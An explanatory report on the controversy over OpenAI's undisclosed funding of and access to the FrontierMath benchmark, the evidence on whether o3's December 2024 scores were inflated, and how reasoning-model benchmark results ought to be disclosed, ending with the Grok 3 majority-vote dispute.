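In mid-January 2025, a user called meemi, whom Meyer describes as an Epoch AI contractor, complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch AI had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding, even after 20 December. meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and was using them to check its models during development, a practice known as validation.

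Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied in the same discussion that the lack of openness was a mistake and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reproduces much of his reply, along with comments by Glazer, who confirmed on Reddit that OpenAI had the dataset and had used it to run its own tests of o3.

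Epoch AI then published a formal statement on who funded and owned FrontierMath and who had access to it. A timeline by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the statement and a Twitter apology from Besiroglu under 24 January. The public learned that OpenAI owned the test about five weeks after learning o3's score.

### What OpenAI paid for

OpenAI commissioned all 300 problems in the main FrontierMath set. According to Epoch AI's statement, OpenAI owns the problems and can see all of them, along with the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

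OpenAI also commissioned a harder set of problems, which became Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the fullest account of what OpenAI can see in both sets. Its numbers predate the 2026 corrections and exclude the public sample problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problems OpenAI can see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI can see | 237 | 28 |
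| Solutions withheld from OpenAI | 53 | 20 |

Tier 4 is better protected because OpenAI has neither the questions nor the answers for its 20 withheld problems, whereas it has every question in Tiers 1–3.

The amount OpenAI paid is not public. *Our funding*, published by Epoch AI, lists the development of FrontierMath among Epoch AI's collaborations for 2024 and 2025 but gives no amount. One rough outside estimate, based on Epoch AI's job adverts and its fees of $300 to $1,000 per problem, put the total cost between $400,000 and $2 million. That estimate was for about 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI commissioned, so the true figure may be lower. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for an earlier pilot.

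### Conflicting accounts

Besiroglu's account and Epoch AI's formal statement appear to conflict on whether Epoch AI could have told the contributing mathematicians who was paying. Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access to the data. A few days later, Epoch AI wrote that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company sponsored the work.

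Both can be true if the contract only prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI. Besiroglu also said that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was providing funding, without naming it. Epoch AI could therefore have told all of them, but did not do so systematically. It is less clear whether it could have added that the sponsor would receive their problems. Epoch AI was free to name OpenAI after 20 December, but only explained in late January who owned the problems and who had access to them.

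The accounts also differ on whether the holdout set existed yet. In January, Besiroglu described an "unseen-by-OpenAI" set that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", as if it already existed. Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing it, and the formal statement supports his account. "Unseen" was also misleading, because OpenAI was going to receive the questions.

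Search Engine Journal quotes Glazer as promising that Epoch AI would test o3 with OpenAI having "zero prior exposure to the holdout problems" and that the test would be "airtight". Under the published terms, Epoch AI could keep that promise only if it ran the test before it gave OpenAI the questions.

Besiroglu wrote on Twitter on 20 December that the holdout set was independently funded. In January, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI would own those problems because it had commissioned them. The plan may have changed between the two statements, or the first may have been wrong. Epoch AI later received $70,000 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, in March 2025, for "FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements", but Epoch AI does not say on its funding page whether any of this went towards the holdout set.

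### The contributors' complaints

Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, wrote that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath told her they had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access. She added that most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known (quoted in TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, 2025). Hong did not say how she found these six among the more than 60 contributors, so her post does not show how common this view was.

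A mathematician who contributed to FrontierMath commented on the forum post *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that it had been clear "reading between the lines" that the project had an industry sponsor, probably OpenAI. The mathematician thought the work did more to advance AI and less to make it safe than their other research, and drafted an email to withdraw. They never sent it, and later thought staying had been the right decision.

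Some contributors may have joined to help outsiders measure how dangerous AI was becoming, which would have given them a reason to refuse work that would help a company build more capable models. Others may have accepted lower pay because they believed they were working for a nonprofit. One commenter replied that Epoch AI had described FrontierMath as a mathematics benchmark, not a safety project. That is a fair reply to complaints about the project's purpose, but people deciding whether to take a job still need to know who will receive the work.

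Epoch AI accepted this criticism and said it was contacting contributors individually. The criticism would be just as strong if OpenAI had never trained on any of the problems and o3's 25% score were accurate.

### One company's exclusive access

Hong also objected that OpenAI had access to the problems and its competitors did not. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer compared OpenAI to a rich child who gets the questions before a mathematics test and has plenty of help preparing answers, while the other children first see them on the day of the test.

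Romer thought the holdout set offered no real protection, because OpenAI could hire mathematicians to solve the 50 problems or pay the people who had written them. OpenAI could have afforded this, since each problem would take a specialist a few hours or days. But Romer had no evidence that OpenAI had done it or planned to, and the objection does not apply to the withheld Tier 4 problems, because OpenAI did not receive the questions.

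He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI independently assess o3. Epoch AI did test the released o3 in April 2025 and published a score far below OpenAI's. But Romer was right about o3-preview, the model that had scored 25%, because nobody outside OpenAI has published a FrontierMath result for it.

One argument for giving a developer access is that a small institute may be unable to afford the computation needed to measure the best a model can do. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* estimated that OpenAI had spent about $400,000 on the ARC puzzles, which might pay for two or three researchers at Epoch AI.

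But this does not require giving the developer the answers. The developer can run the model and send its output to the institute for grading, as OpenAI and Epoch AI later did with ChatGPT Agent. Any company whose model Epoch AI tests through an API also receives the questions on its servers. Epoch AI ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another company's servers "for data security". OpenAI had an advantage because it could keep the questions, read the solutions and repeat the test whenever it liked.

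### Using a test without training on it

The most obvious way to misuse a test is to train a model on the answers, but a developer can also benefit from running the test repeatedly. Developers try many changes to a model and keep those that improve its results, a process known as hill climbing. This requires a test on which the model gets some problems right and others wrong. The best models had nearly mastered the older mathematics tests, so a hard new one was valuable. OpenAI could test a new version on FrontierMath every day, while a competitor would learn its score only when Epoch AI tested a finished model.

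Using the benchmark to guide development can produce a model that is better at mathematics in general. In that case, its score is genuine, and it should do equally well on a holdout set. The complaint is that one company had a useful development tool that its competitors lacked, and that mathematicians had unknowingly helped to build it.

Repeated testing can also inflate a score by chance. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model on 180 problems, and each version can solve 10% of problems of this kind. The standard error of each score would be 2.2 points. If chance affected each version's score independently, the best of the ten would score 13% or 14% on average, and the best of a thousand about 18%. Chance affects versions of the same model in similar ways when they are tested on the same problems, so the real effect would be smaller. Choosing the highest-scoring version could add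 a few points to a score, but is very unlikely to turn 10% into 25%.

*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* suggests that the written solutions would also be good material for testing a process reward model, a second model that some reasoning systems use to judge each step of a solution. Developers have to check whether it can tell sound steps from unsound ones, which is difficult for problems that few people can solve. The post does not claim that OpenAI used the solutions this way, and OpenAI has never confirmed that o3 had a process reward model.

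A commenter doubted that exclusive access gave OpenAI much of an advantage, because it could set aside some of its own training data for validation or hire mathematicians to write new problems. The post's author agreed that hiring mathematicians would not have taken long, but thought that the set-aside training data would be less effective. If the commenter is right, exclusive access mainly saved OpenAI some time and money.

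### OpenAI's denial

Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". According to the statements bruce collected, he also said that OpenAI had not trained on data derived from FrontierMath, inspired by it or aimed at it. He said he was "extremely confident" of this because OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it fixed the training data. He added that OpenAI had looked at o3's FrontierMath results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

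McAleese's statement goes well beyond the verbal promise not to train on the problems. If he is right, OpenAI could not have used FrontierMath to guide changes to o3-preview or to choose the version that happened to score best. meemi welcomed the statement and wrote that, if it was true, the rumour about validation had been wrong and misleading.

The dates fit his account. OpenAI used a set named FrontierMath 2024-11-26, which suggests that Epoch AI completed it on 26 November, 24 days before the announcement. One forum user thought that Epoch AI had begun collecting problems only around September. The dates alone do not rule out contamination, because OpenAI may have received some of the problems earlier and a developer can do some extra training in a few weeks. But they leave little time for months of development guided by the test.

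McAleese's denial does not cover the choice of test settings. After choosing the model, OpenAI could have tried different numbers of samples or different scaffolds on the same 180 problems and announced the best result. That would be a mild form of contamination, and OpenAI has not said whether it did this.

McAleese was also speaking as an OpenAI employee, and no outsider has been able to check his statement. Meyer quotes Gary Marcus, who called for OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". McAleese answered the question about training, but OpenAI published no records to support his answer.

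Epoch AI did not mention the verbal promise in its formal statement. Several people had urged it to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician replied that this would not be very reassuring, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it, and people often train on test data without noticing. Another participant thought a written promise would still help, since breaking it would carry a greater legal risk. Both points seem right, and they explain why a holdout set would be more useful than a verbal or written promise.

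Glazer believed that OpenAI's score was "legit" and that the company had no incentive to lie about internal results, but he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had done its own test. Romer thought Glazer's view of OpenAI's incentives was naive. He argued that a technology company can gain from a lie that people believe only briefly, because it may dominate the market before they find out. That is a reason not to rely on OpenAI's reputation alone, but it is not evidence that the company lied.

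### Later models on the withheld problems

Epoch AI has compared how three later OpenAI models did on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on those whose solutions it did not. The results are in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and two earlier Epoch AI posts, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. For GPT-5 Pro, the table counts a problem as solved if the model got it right in either of two runs.

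| Model | Set | OpenAI had the solutions | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

The models did worse on the Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the other Tier 4 problems. If OpenAI had trained the models on those solutions, they should have done better on those problems. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's results showed "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model did better on the problems OpenAI had seen than on others like them.

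GPT-5.2 Pro's advantage on the withheld problems is surprisingly large. If its 15 correct answers had fallen at random among the 48 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. Most likely, the 20 withheld problems are easier, or fewer of them had errors. The other two models showed the same pattern, but they are related and took the same test, so their results add little independent evidence.

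Contamination could be hidden if the withheld problems are much easier than the others, because a model might do better on them even though it had seen the answers to the others. Epoch AI could check this by giving the same breakdown for models from companies without access to the solutions. If Google's models also do much better on the 20 withheld problems, those problems are probably easier. If OpenAI's models do better on them by an unusually small margin, that would be a reason to suspect contamination.

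On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the withheld problems. Epoch AI says the difference is not statistically significant. A rough calculation gives the same result, with a 95% range from 4 points higher on the withheld problems to 25 points higher on the others. The result is compatible with anything from no contamination to a large amount.

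The holdout problems in Tiers 1–3 may also differ from the rest. Search Engine Journal quotes Glazer as saying that Epoch AI was choosing them at random from problems it was about to add to FrontierMath. They would therefore all be newer than the 180 problems OpenAI used in December 2024. Even a clear difference between scores on the holdout problems and scores on the others could be partly due to a difference in difficulty.

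None of this is direct evidence about o3. OpenAI trained these models later, after it had had the problems for longer, so finding no sign that access raised their scores would be mildly reassuring about the score announced in December 2024. Epoch AI tested the released o3 on all 290 problems but does not appear to have published a separate score for the 53 holdout problems. Since o3 solved only about 29 problems in all, it would be expected to solve about five of those 53, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect.

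### Whether contamination explains the 25%

Nobody has tested whether contamination explains o3-preview's score. OpenAI had the opportunity to train on the problems, but nobody has produced evidence that it did, and the indirect evidence mostly suggests that it didn't.

The released o3 scored about 10% on a set for which OpenAI had more than four-fifths of the solutions. A model that had learned those solutions should have done far better, so it is very unlikely that OpenAI had trained the released model heavily on them. This reasoning doesn't cover o3-preview, which was a different model.

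o3-preview's lower score of about 7%, probably from single attempts, is more direct evidence. It suggests that the model rarely found the right answer without extra resources. A model that had memorised a quarter of the answers would not normally need many attempts or very long reasoning to produce them. Training on a few related problems could have had a weaker effect that showed up only with more computation, but then the computation would still be doing much of the work.

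The test that Glazer promised would have been large enough to detect serious contamination. If the 53 holdout problems were about as hard as the others, a model with a true score of 25% would solve about 13 of them, and one with a true score of 10% would solve about five. OpenAI could still run this test if it has kept o3-preview, with Epoch AI grading the answers. OpenAI has since received the questions, but a model saved in December 2024 cannot have learned from them. OpenAI would have to use the original settings, and Epoch AI would have to leave out the problems found to be faulty.

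### What Epoch AI discloses now

Epoch AI now states on its FrontierMath results pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Its posts on individual OpenAI models also give the number of problems and solutions OpenAI has and, for some models, separate scores for the withheld problems. If Epoch AI had published this information on 20 December 2024, much of what came out in January would already have been public.

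In *Our funding*, Epoch AI commits to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. The page lists paid work for several AI companies, including Google DeepMind and xAI. When xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, which scored 2% on Tier 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would have published the results whatever they were.

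Epoch AI has also changed its access terms for a newer project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that mathematicians have not yet solved. Companies can pay to use the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch AI promises to offer everyone the same terms and give no one exclusive access. Hong's complaint about a single company's privileges would not apply to this arrangement.

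OpenAI still pays for work on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's funding page lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for 2026, probably the review that led to the corrections in June. OpenAI's funding of the audit is another possible conflict of interest because its models are tested on FrontierMath, though the corrections changed the rankings little.

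## The other scores shown in December

OpenAI also reported o3's results on four better-known tests in the December livestream: two in programming, one in mathematics and one in science. The released o3 scored slightly lower on all four, but the drops were small compared with those on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath.

| Test | What it asks | OpenAI, December 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Epoch AI, released o3 |
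|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported bug in a real open-source program | 71.7% | 69.1% | 62% |
| Codeforces | Solve programming contest problems; the score is a rating, as in chess | 2727 | 2706 | none |
| AIME 2024 | Answer 30 school contest questions with whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 96.7% | 91.6% | none (84% on similar practice exams) |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level | 87.7% | 83.3% | 82% |

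Thompson (2024), a consultant who tracks AI models, lists the December scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) repeats the April scores for SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. The AIME score comes from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on a competing model whose other figures for o3 match OpenAI's exactly. The April Codeforces rating comes from a release-day newsletter by 42neurons.

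Epoch AI's page *o3* doesn't state the reasoning effort or number of runs behind its scores. Its 82% on GPQA Diamond is within three questions of OpenAI's result, so an outside tester confirmed OpenAI's claim for the released model on this test.

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's score is seven points below OpenAI's, a bigger gap than the one between OpenAI's December and April scores. The scaffold probably matters a lot, because a model has to find its way around a large program before it can fix anything. *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors* (Buntz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 used an average of 37 command-line interactions per bug, and more than 100 for some. A scaffold with worse tools or a tighter limit on steps could easily lower the score by a few points.

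### Small gaps near the top of the scale

A drop from 96.7% to 91.6% on the AIME looks minor, but the error rate more than doubled:

December: 100 − 96.7 = 3.3% wrong

April: 100 − 91.6 = 8.4% wrong

8.4 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 2.5

The model got about one in 30 AIME questions wrong in the December results, compared with about one in 12 in the April results. A model that gets 29 of 30 questions right can't outscore another good model by many points, even if it is much stronger.

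The same arithmetic makes the AIME result unreliable, because 5 points on this test is only one and a half questions. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) recorded AIME 2024 scores from 60% to 83% in repeated runs of a single model. The scores of a model as good as o3 vary less because it misses fewer questions. But if the released o3 had a 91.6% chance of answering each question correctly, it would still get at least 29 of the 30 right in about 27% of runs. The December score could therefore have come from a lucky run of a model no better than the released one.

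Odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, treat gaps at both ends of the scale alike, whereas percentage points make gaps near the top look small and error rates make gaps near the bottom look small. On the AIME, o3-preview's odds were 29 to 1 and the released model's were about 11 to 1, a ratio of 2.7. The table compares the December scores with those of the released o3, using its high-effort score for ARC-AGI-1 and Epoch AI's first result for FrontierMath.

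| Test | December | Released o3 | Gap in points | Error rate multiplied by | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 60.8% | 26.7 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | about 10% | 15 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, 6 samples | 75.7% | 60.8% | 14.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 91.6% | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 83.3% | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 69.1% | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

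Measured in odds, the AIME gap is about as large as the FrontierMath gap, though far less certain. The gaps on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified are small by any measure. The Codeforces gap is also small. Under the rating formula, a competitor rated 2727 finishes ahead of one rated 2706 about 53% of the time.

The gap on GPQA Diamond could also have been larger. The best score on Epoch AI's list is now 97%, so faulty questions did not limit o3-preview to 87.7%.

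### Attempts, tools and tasks

OpenAI ran all the April tests at high reasoning effort. Its December settings are harder to determine, and they differ from test to test.

The Codeforces rating is the best documented of these scores. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI published in February 2025, gives a rating of 2724 for an early checkpoint of o3 (a version saved partway through training). OpenAI generated 1,162 solutions to each problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and submitted up to ten. A problem counted as solved if any submission passed. The paper's rating is three points from the one shown on the livestream, so the December result very probably came from the same setup or one much like it.

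The paper gives results for each of 102 problems from twelve contests. These results imply that the model would have solved about 46 problems with one attempt at each and about 62 with ten attempts picked at random. With the ten highest-ranked attempts, it solved 73. For one of those 73, only 6 of the model's 1,162 attempts were correct, but at least one of those 6 was among the ten highest-ranked.

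The December Codeforces rating therefore depended on about as many samples per problem as the 87.5% score on ARC-AGI-1. For another programming contest, the International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI generated 1,024 solutions per problem, the same number as in the larger ARC-AGI-1 run. OpenAI seems to have normally used around a thousand samples when it wanted to show what o3 could do.

OpenAI's April release post explains the effort setting but not how many attempts the Codeforces rating was based on. In June 2025, OpenAI published lower figures for o3 at medium effort to compare it with o3-pro. *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its 'Most Intelligent Model'* (Johnivan, 2025) gives o3's first-attempt rating as 2517, which is 189 points below the April rating. The lower effort may not be the only reason for the difference, because the April run may have used more attempts, or tools.

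SWE-bench Verified is the best-matched of the four. OpenAI gave each model five tries at producing a patch, the set of code changes meant to fix the bug, and averaged the results over three trials. In its system card for o1, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI explained that it averages the success rate over the tries that produce a usable patch. This does not inflate the score as taking the best of five would, and the model does not see which patch passes the tests. If OpenAI scored o3 the same way, the 71.7% is a fair estimate of its success in one attempt.

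The December and April scores may be based on different sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but in April OpenAI left out 23 that would not run on its systems. If the December score covers all 500, o3-preview solved about 358 of them. Its score on the 477 tasks used in April would then be 70.3% if it had solved all 23 omitted tasks, and 75.2% if it had solved none of them. The gap between the two models would be 1 to 6 points. OpenAI may have left out the same tasks in December, in which case no correction is necessary.

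The number of attempts behind the December AIME score is unclear. A score of 96.7% is 29 of 30 questions, which could come from a single run or from a majority vote. OpenAI's AIME chart for o3-mini does include the result of a vote over 64 samples. The April score of 91.6% falls between 27 and 28 correct answers, so it must be an average over several runs. If the December score came from a vote, voting explains part of the gap between the two scores.

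Access to Python could matter even more. On the 2025 AIME, the released o3 scored 88.9% without tools and 98.4% with Python, 9.5 points higher. The April score for the 2024 contest was probably without tools, since *MiniMax-M1* lists it beside the 88.9% score. If o3-preview could run Python in December, that alone might explain its higher score.

The December score on GPQA Diamond can't have come from a single run, because it falls between the scores for 173 correct answers out of 198 (87.4%) and 174 (87.9%). OpenAI must have averaged several runs or several votes. The 4.4-point gap between the two o3 results is about nine questions. That is more than most of the variation *Evaluation is All You Need* found on this test, where nearly all the listed runs of its model scored between 64% and 70%. The gap therefore probably reflects a real difference in the model or the settings.

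Voting would probably have helped less on GPQA Diamond than on the AIME. Johnivan reports that o3 at medium effort got 81% of answers right, and that it answered 67% of the questions correctly in all four attempts. If every question had been equally hard for o3, the second figure would have been 43% (0.81⁴). It was therefore reliably right on most questions and much worse on the rest. Because each question has only a few options, o3's wrong answers to the hard ones would often be the same, so a vote would not help much.

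Changing the settings can move a score by more than the gaps between the December and April results. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for two later OpenAI reasoning models at each effort level. The larger model scored 56.3% on AIME 2024 at low effort without tools and 96.6% at high effort with them. The same change raised its GPQA Diamond score by about 14 points and its Codeforces rating by about 1,000 points.

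### Why only two large gaps?

The released o3 scored far below o3-preview on the two tests for which OpenAI had given o3-preview unusual preparation or resources. For ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview had puzzle training and up to 1,024 samples per task, and for FrontierMath it had "aggressive" settings. The two models scored about the same on the other tests. If the released o3 were much worse at reasoning in general, it should have scored lower on science questions and bug fixes too. The simplest explanation is that it was nearly as capable as o3-preview, and that most of o3-preview's extra points came from the compute and the puzzle training.

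OpenAI's later figures for o3 support this. At medium effort it scored 90% on AIME 2024 and 81% on GPQA Diamond, each only about two points lower than at high effort. On ARC-AGI-1 the gap between the two settings was up to eight points. If the released o3 mainly lacked compute, one would expect it to lose little on questions it could already answer with moderate reasoning and more on the ARC puzzles.

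The August 2025 table in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* also has a FrontierMath score for the released o3, 15.8% at high effort with Python. OpenAI produced both this score and the 25.2%, which removes one complication from the comparison. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9. o3 is unlikely to have been only half as good at these problems as o3-mini, for which OpenAI had claimed 32%, so OpenAI had probably switched to more modest settings or a different set of problems by August.

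The Codeforces rating is the hardest score to explain this way. OpenAI took more than a thousand samples per problem there too in December, yet the released model's rating was almost the same. If OpenAI used as many samples in April, the explanation holds, because similar compute gave similar ratings. If it used far fewer, the released model must have been better at programming than o3-preview, or have had tools that made up for the missing samples. Tools could have made up a good part of the difference, as they added 159 points to the larger gpt-oss model's rating at high effort.

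The released model could also be weaker than the December one despite the similar scores. OpenAI says it trained the released o3 to decide when and how to use tools, which would help it fix bugs even if its reasoning had got worse. The tuning for practical use might also have preserved the model's skill in programming and science, which customers pay for, while making it worse at unfamiliar puzzles and research mathematics. Training would then explain the two large gaps and four small ones, and the amount of compute would matter little.

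Six tests are also too few to tell these explanations apart, especially when the AIME gap depends on one or two questions. The small gaps make it unlikely that OpenAI released a much weaker model under the same name, but we can't infer from them how o3-preview would have scored on ARC-AGI-1 or FrontierMath with the settings customers had.

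## How scores from reasoning models are reported

In 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o to score 43% on ARC-AGI-1. He had the model write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and checked which reproduced the examples. In ARC Prize's ordinary test, GPT-4o scored 9% on the public evaluation tasks and 5% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published three months before OpenAI announced o3, mentions his result and concludes that when a model can use a variable amount of compute, there is "no objective way to report a single benchmark score".

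### What a reader needs to know

A score from a reasoning model is still useful if the reader knows how the tester obtained it. The following information is enough in most cases.

- The exact version of the model. OpenAI used the name "o3" for two different models.
- Whether customers can buy that model with the same settings.
- The number of samples per problem, and how the system combined them. A vote, a checker and pass@n can give very different scores from the same samples.
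- The reasoning effort.
- The token limit, and preferably how often the model reached it.
- The tools and scaffold.
- The cost per problem, and the price behind that figure.
- The set of problems, including its version and size.
- Whether the model or its developers had seen the problems, or others like them.
- What the tester did about missing answers.
- Who ran the test, and who paid for it.

The table applies this list to the two headline scores from December 2024. "Later" means the information came out after the announcement, and "never" means it has not come out.

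| Information | 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | 25.2% on FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Later: not the model OpenAI released | Later: not the model OpenAI released |
| Availability | December: not yet on sale. Later: OpenAI released a different model with less compute | December: not yet on sale. Later: OpenAI released a different model |
| Samples | December: 1,024. Never: how the system combined them | Never |
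| Reasoning effort | Later: that there was a setting. Never: its value | December: "aggressive test time settings". Never: any detail |
| Token limit | Never, though ARC Prize gave the tokens used | Never |
| Tools and scaffold | Never | Never |
| Cost | December: withheld. Later: estimates from other models' prices | Never |
| Problems | December: the 100 semi-private tasks | December: the version of 26 November. Later: 180 problems |
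| Exposure | December: training on 300 public tasks. Never: the effect on the score | Later: OpenAI's access to the problems, and its denial that it had trained on them |
| Missing answers | Never | Never |
| Tester | December: ARC Prize | Later: OpenAI alone, which had also paid for the problems |

Readers learned more about the ARC-AGI-1 score than the FrontierMath score, mainly because ARC Prize had run the ARC-AGI-1 test and could publish what it knew. The most important missing detail for FrontierMath is how many attempts the model made at each problem. OpenAI could have stated this in a few words under the bar in its chart, such as "one answer, chosen from 64 attempts", if that is what it did.

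A model's exposure to benchmark data has become the hardest item to report, even for a company that wants to be open about it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those digits. *ARC Prize 2025* treats this as strong evidence that the model had learned from ARC data, but ARC Prize could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it had raised the score.

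### ARC Prize's rules

In June 2025, ARC Prize argued that every benchmark report and model card should give accuracy and cost together, because a developer can raise accuracy by spending more. "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science," it wrote. Its leaderboard plots scores against cost per task, and its current testing policy bases the costs on public retail prices. o3-preview never had a retail price, so ARC Prize had to keep revising its cost estimates.

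ARC Prize called the model "o3" in December and later corrected the name to "o3-preview". Its leaderboard also uses "preview" for results that ARC Prize considers unofficial and that may come from incomplete testing. The two uses are easy to confuse, since ARC Prize verified o3-preview's ARC-AGI-1 scores but only estimated its ARC-AGI-2 score.

When ARC Prize tested the released o3, it marked a few missing answers at medium effort as wrong but excluded the high-effort run, which was mostly unfinished. Its policy now requires it to say when it has left out a reasoning level and why, but doesn't set how many missing answers justify leaving one out, so a run with 30 missing answers could be either scored or excluded.

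For each new model, ARC Prize publishes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. It also publishes the outputs, running times, costs and individual task scores for public tasks. Models get no tools unless the file specifies otherwise. Following these rules would have resolved several questions that the December scores left open.

Although the number of samples made a 12-point difference to o3-preview's score, ARC Prize does not list it among the settings for the file. This omission matters less for a model sold to the public. If the company runs several attempts behind its API, customers benefit from them too, and the price should reflect the cost.

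It matters more for unreleased models, which ARC Prize still tests. Its policy requires it to publish such results within 30 days of the model's public release, but not to retest the version that customers get. ARC Prize did retest o3 within a week, and it has promised in a leaderboard note to retest another model after its release. Retesting therefore seems to be its normal practice, though a written rule would be better.

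The policy also addresses trust in ARC Prize itself, through disclosure and outside review. ARC Prize accepts money and computing credits from AI companies, including OpenAI, and promises to disclose them. When it announced donations from five AI laboratories, it also announced an academic panel to review its methods. Its members include Melanie Mitchell, who had wanted a larger private test set and less training on the puzzles. The panel reviews the policy and the general approach, but not every result.

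### Published standards

Some guidance on reporting evaluations already applies to the o3 case. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires a developer to state which versions of a model it tested. To get full credit, a developer that didn't test the version it deployed must also estimate the difference in capability between that version and the one it tested.

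A similar rule for mathematics and puzzles would have required OpenAI to estimate in April 2025 how much weaker or stronger the released o3 was than o3-preview. OpenAI has never published such an estimate. STREAM warns that earlier snapshots are often less capable than the deployed model, but o3-preview scored higher than the released o3.

Companies do not yet follow the standard consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. All three included several of the recommended details, though often inconsistently, and all three omitted a few. Weaker areas across the industry included example test questions and a detailed account of how the developer got the model to perform as it did, which covers much of what OpenAI left out about FrontierMath.

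Governments have started to write more general guidance. NIST, the American standards agency, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

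A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of AI agents, which use tools or work through long tasks, although many of its recommendations apply to them too. Agent tests raise extra questions about scaffolds, and a scaffold caused the largest dispute that followed o3.

### Grok 3 and the 64-sample vote

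On 19 February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives the model a score of 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, the school mathematics contest, "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The term "cons@64" means a majority vote over 64 samples. xAI's chart showed this result next to a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 samples |
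|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | not shown |

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) reports that o3-mini scored higher than both xAI models in single attempts, and that the smaller Grok scored higher than the larger one. Both results reversed when the Grok models' answers were chosen by a vote over repeated attempts. An OpenAI employee complained that xAI had left out o3-mini's score under the same voting method.

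Igor Babuschkin of xAI called the accusation "Completely Wrong". In a reply quoted in LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*, he told OpenAI, "We just used the same method you guys used", and posted a chart of results for the 2024 contest. He had a point, because OpenAI's charts for o1 had also included votes over 64 samples. But xAI was claiming to have beaten a competitor, and that claim is nearly worthless when only one side gets 64 attempts.

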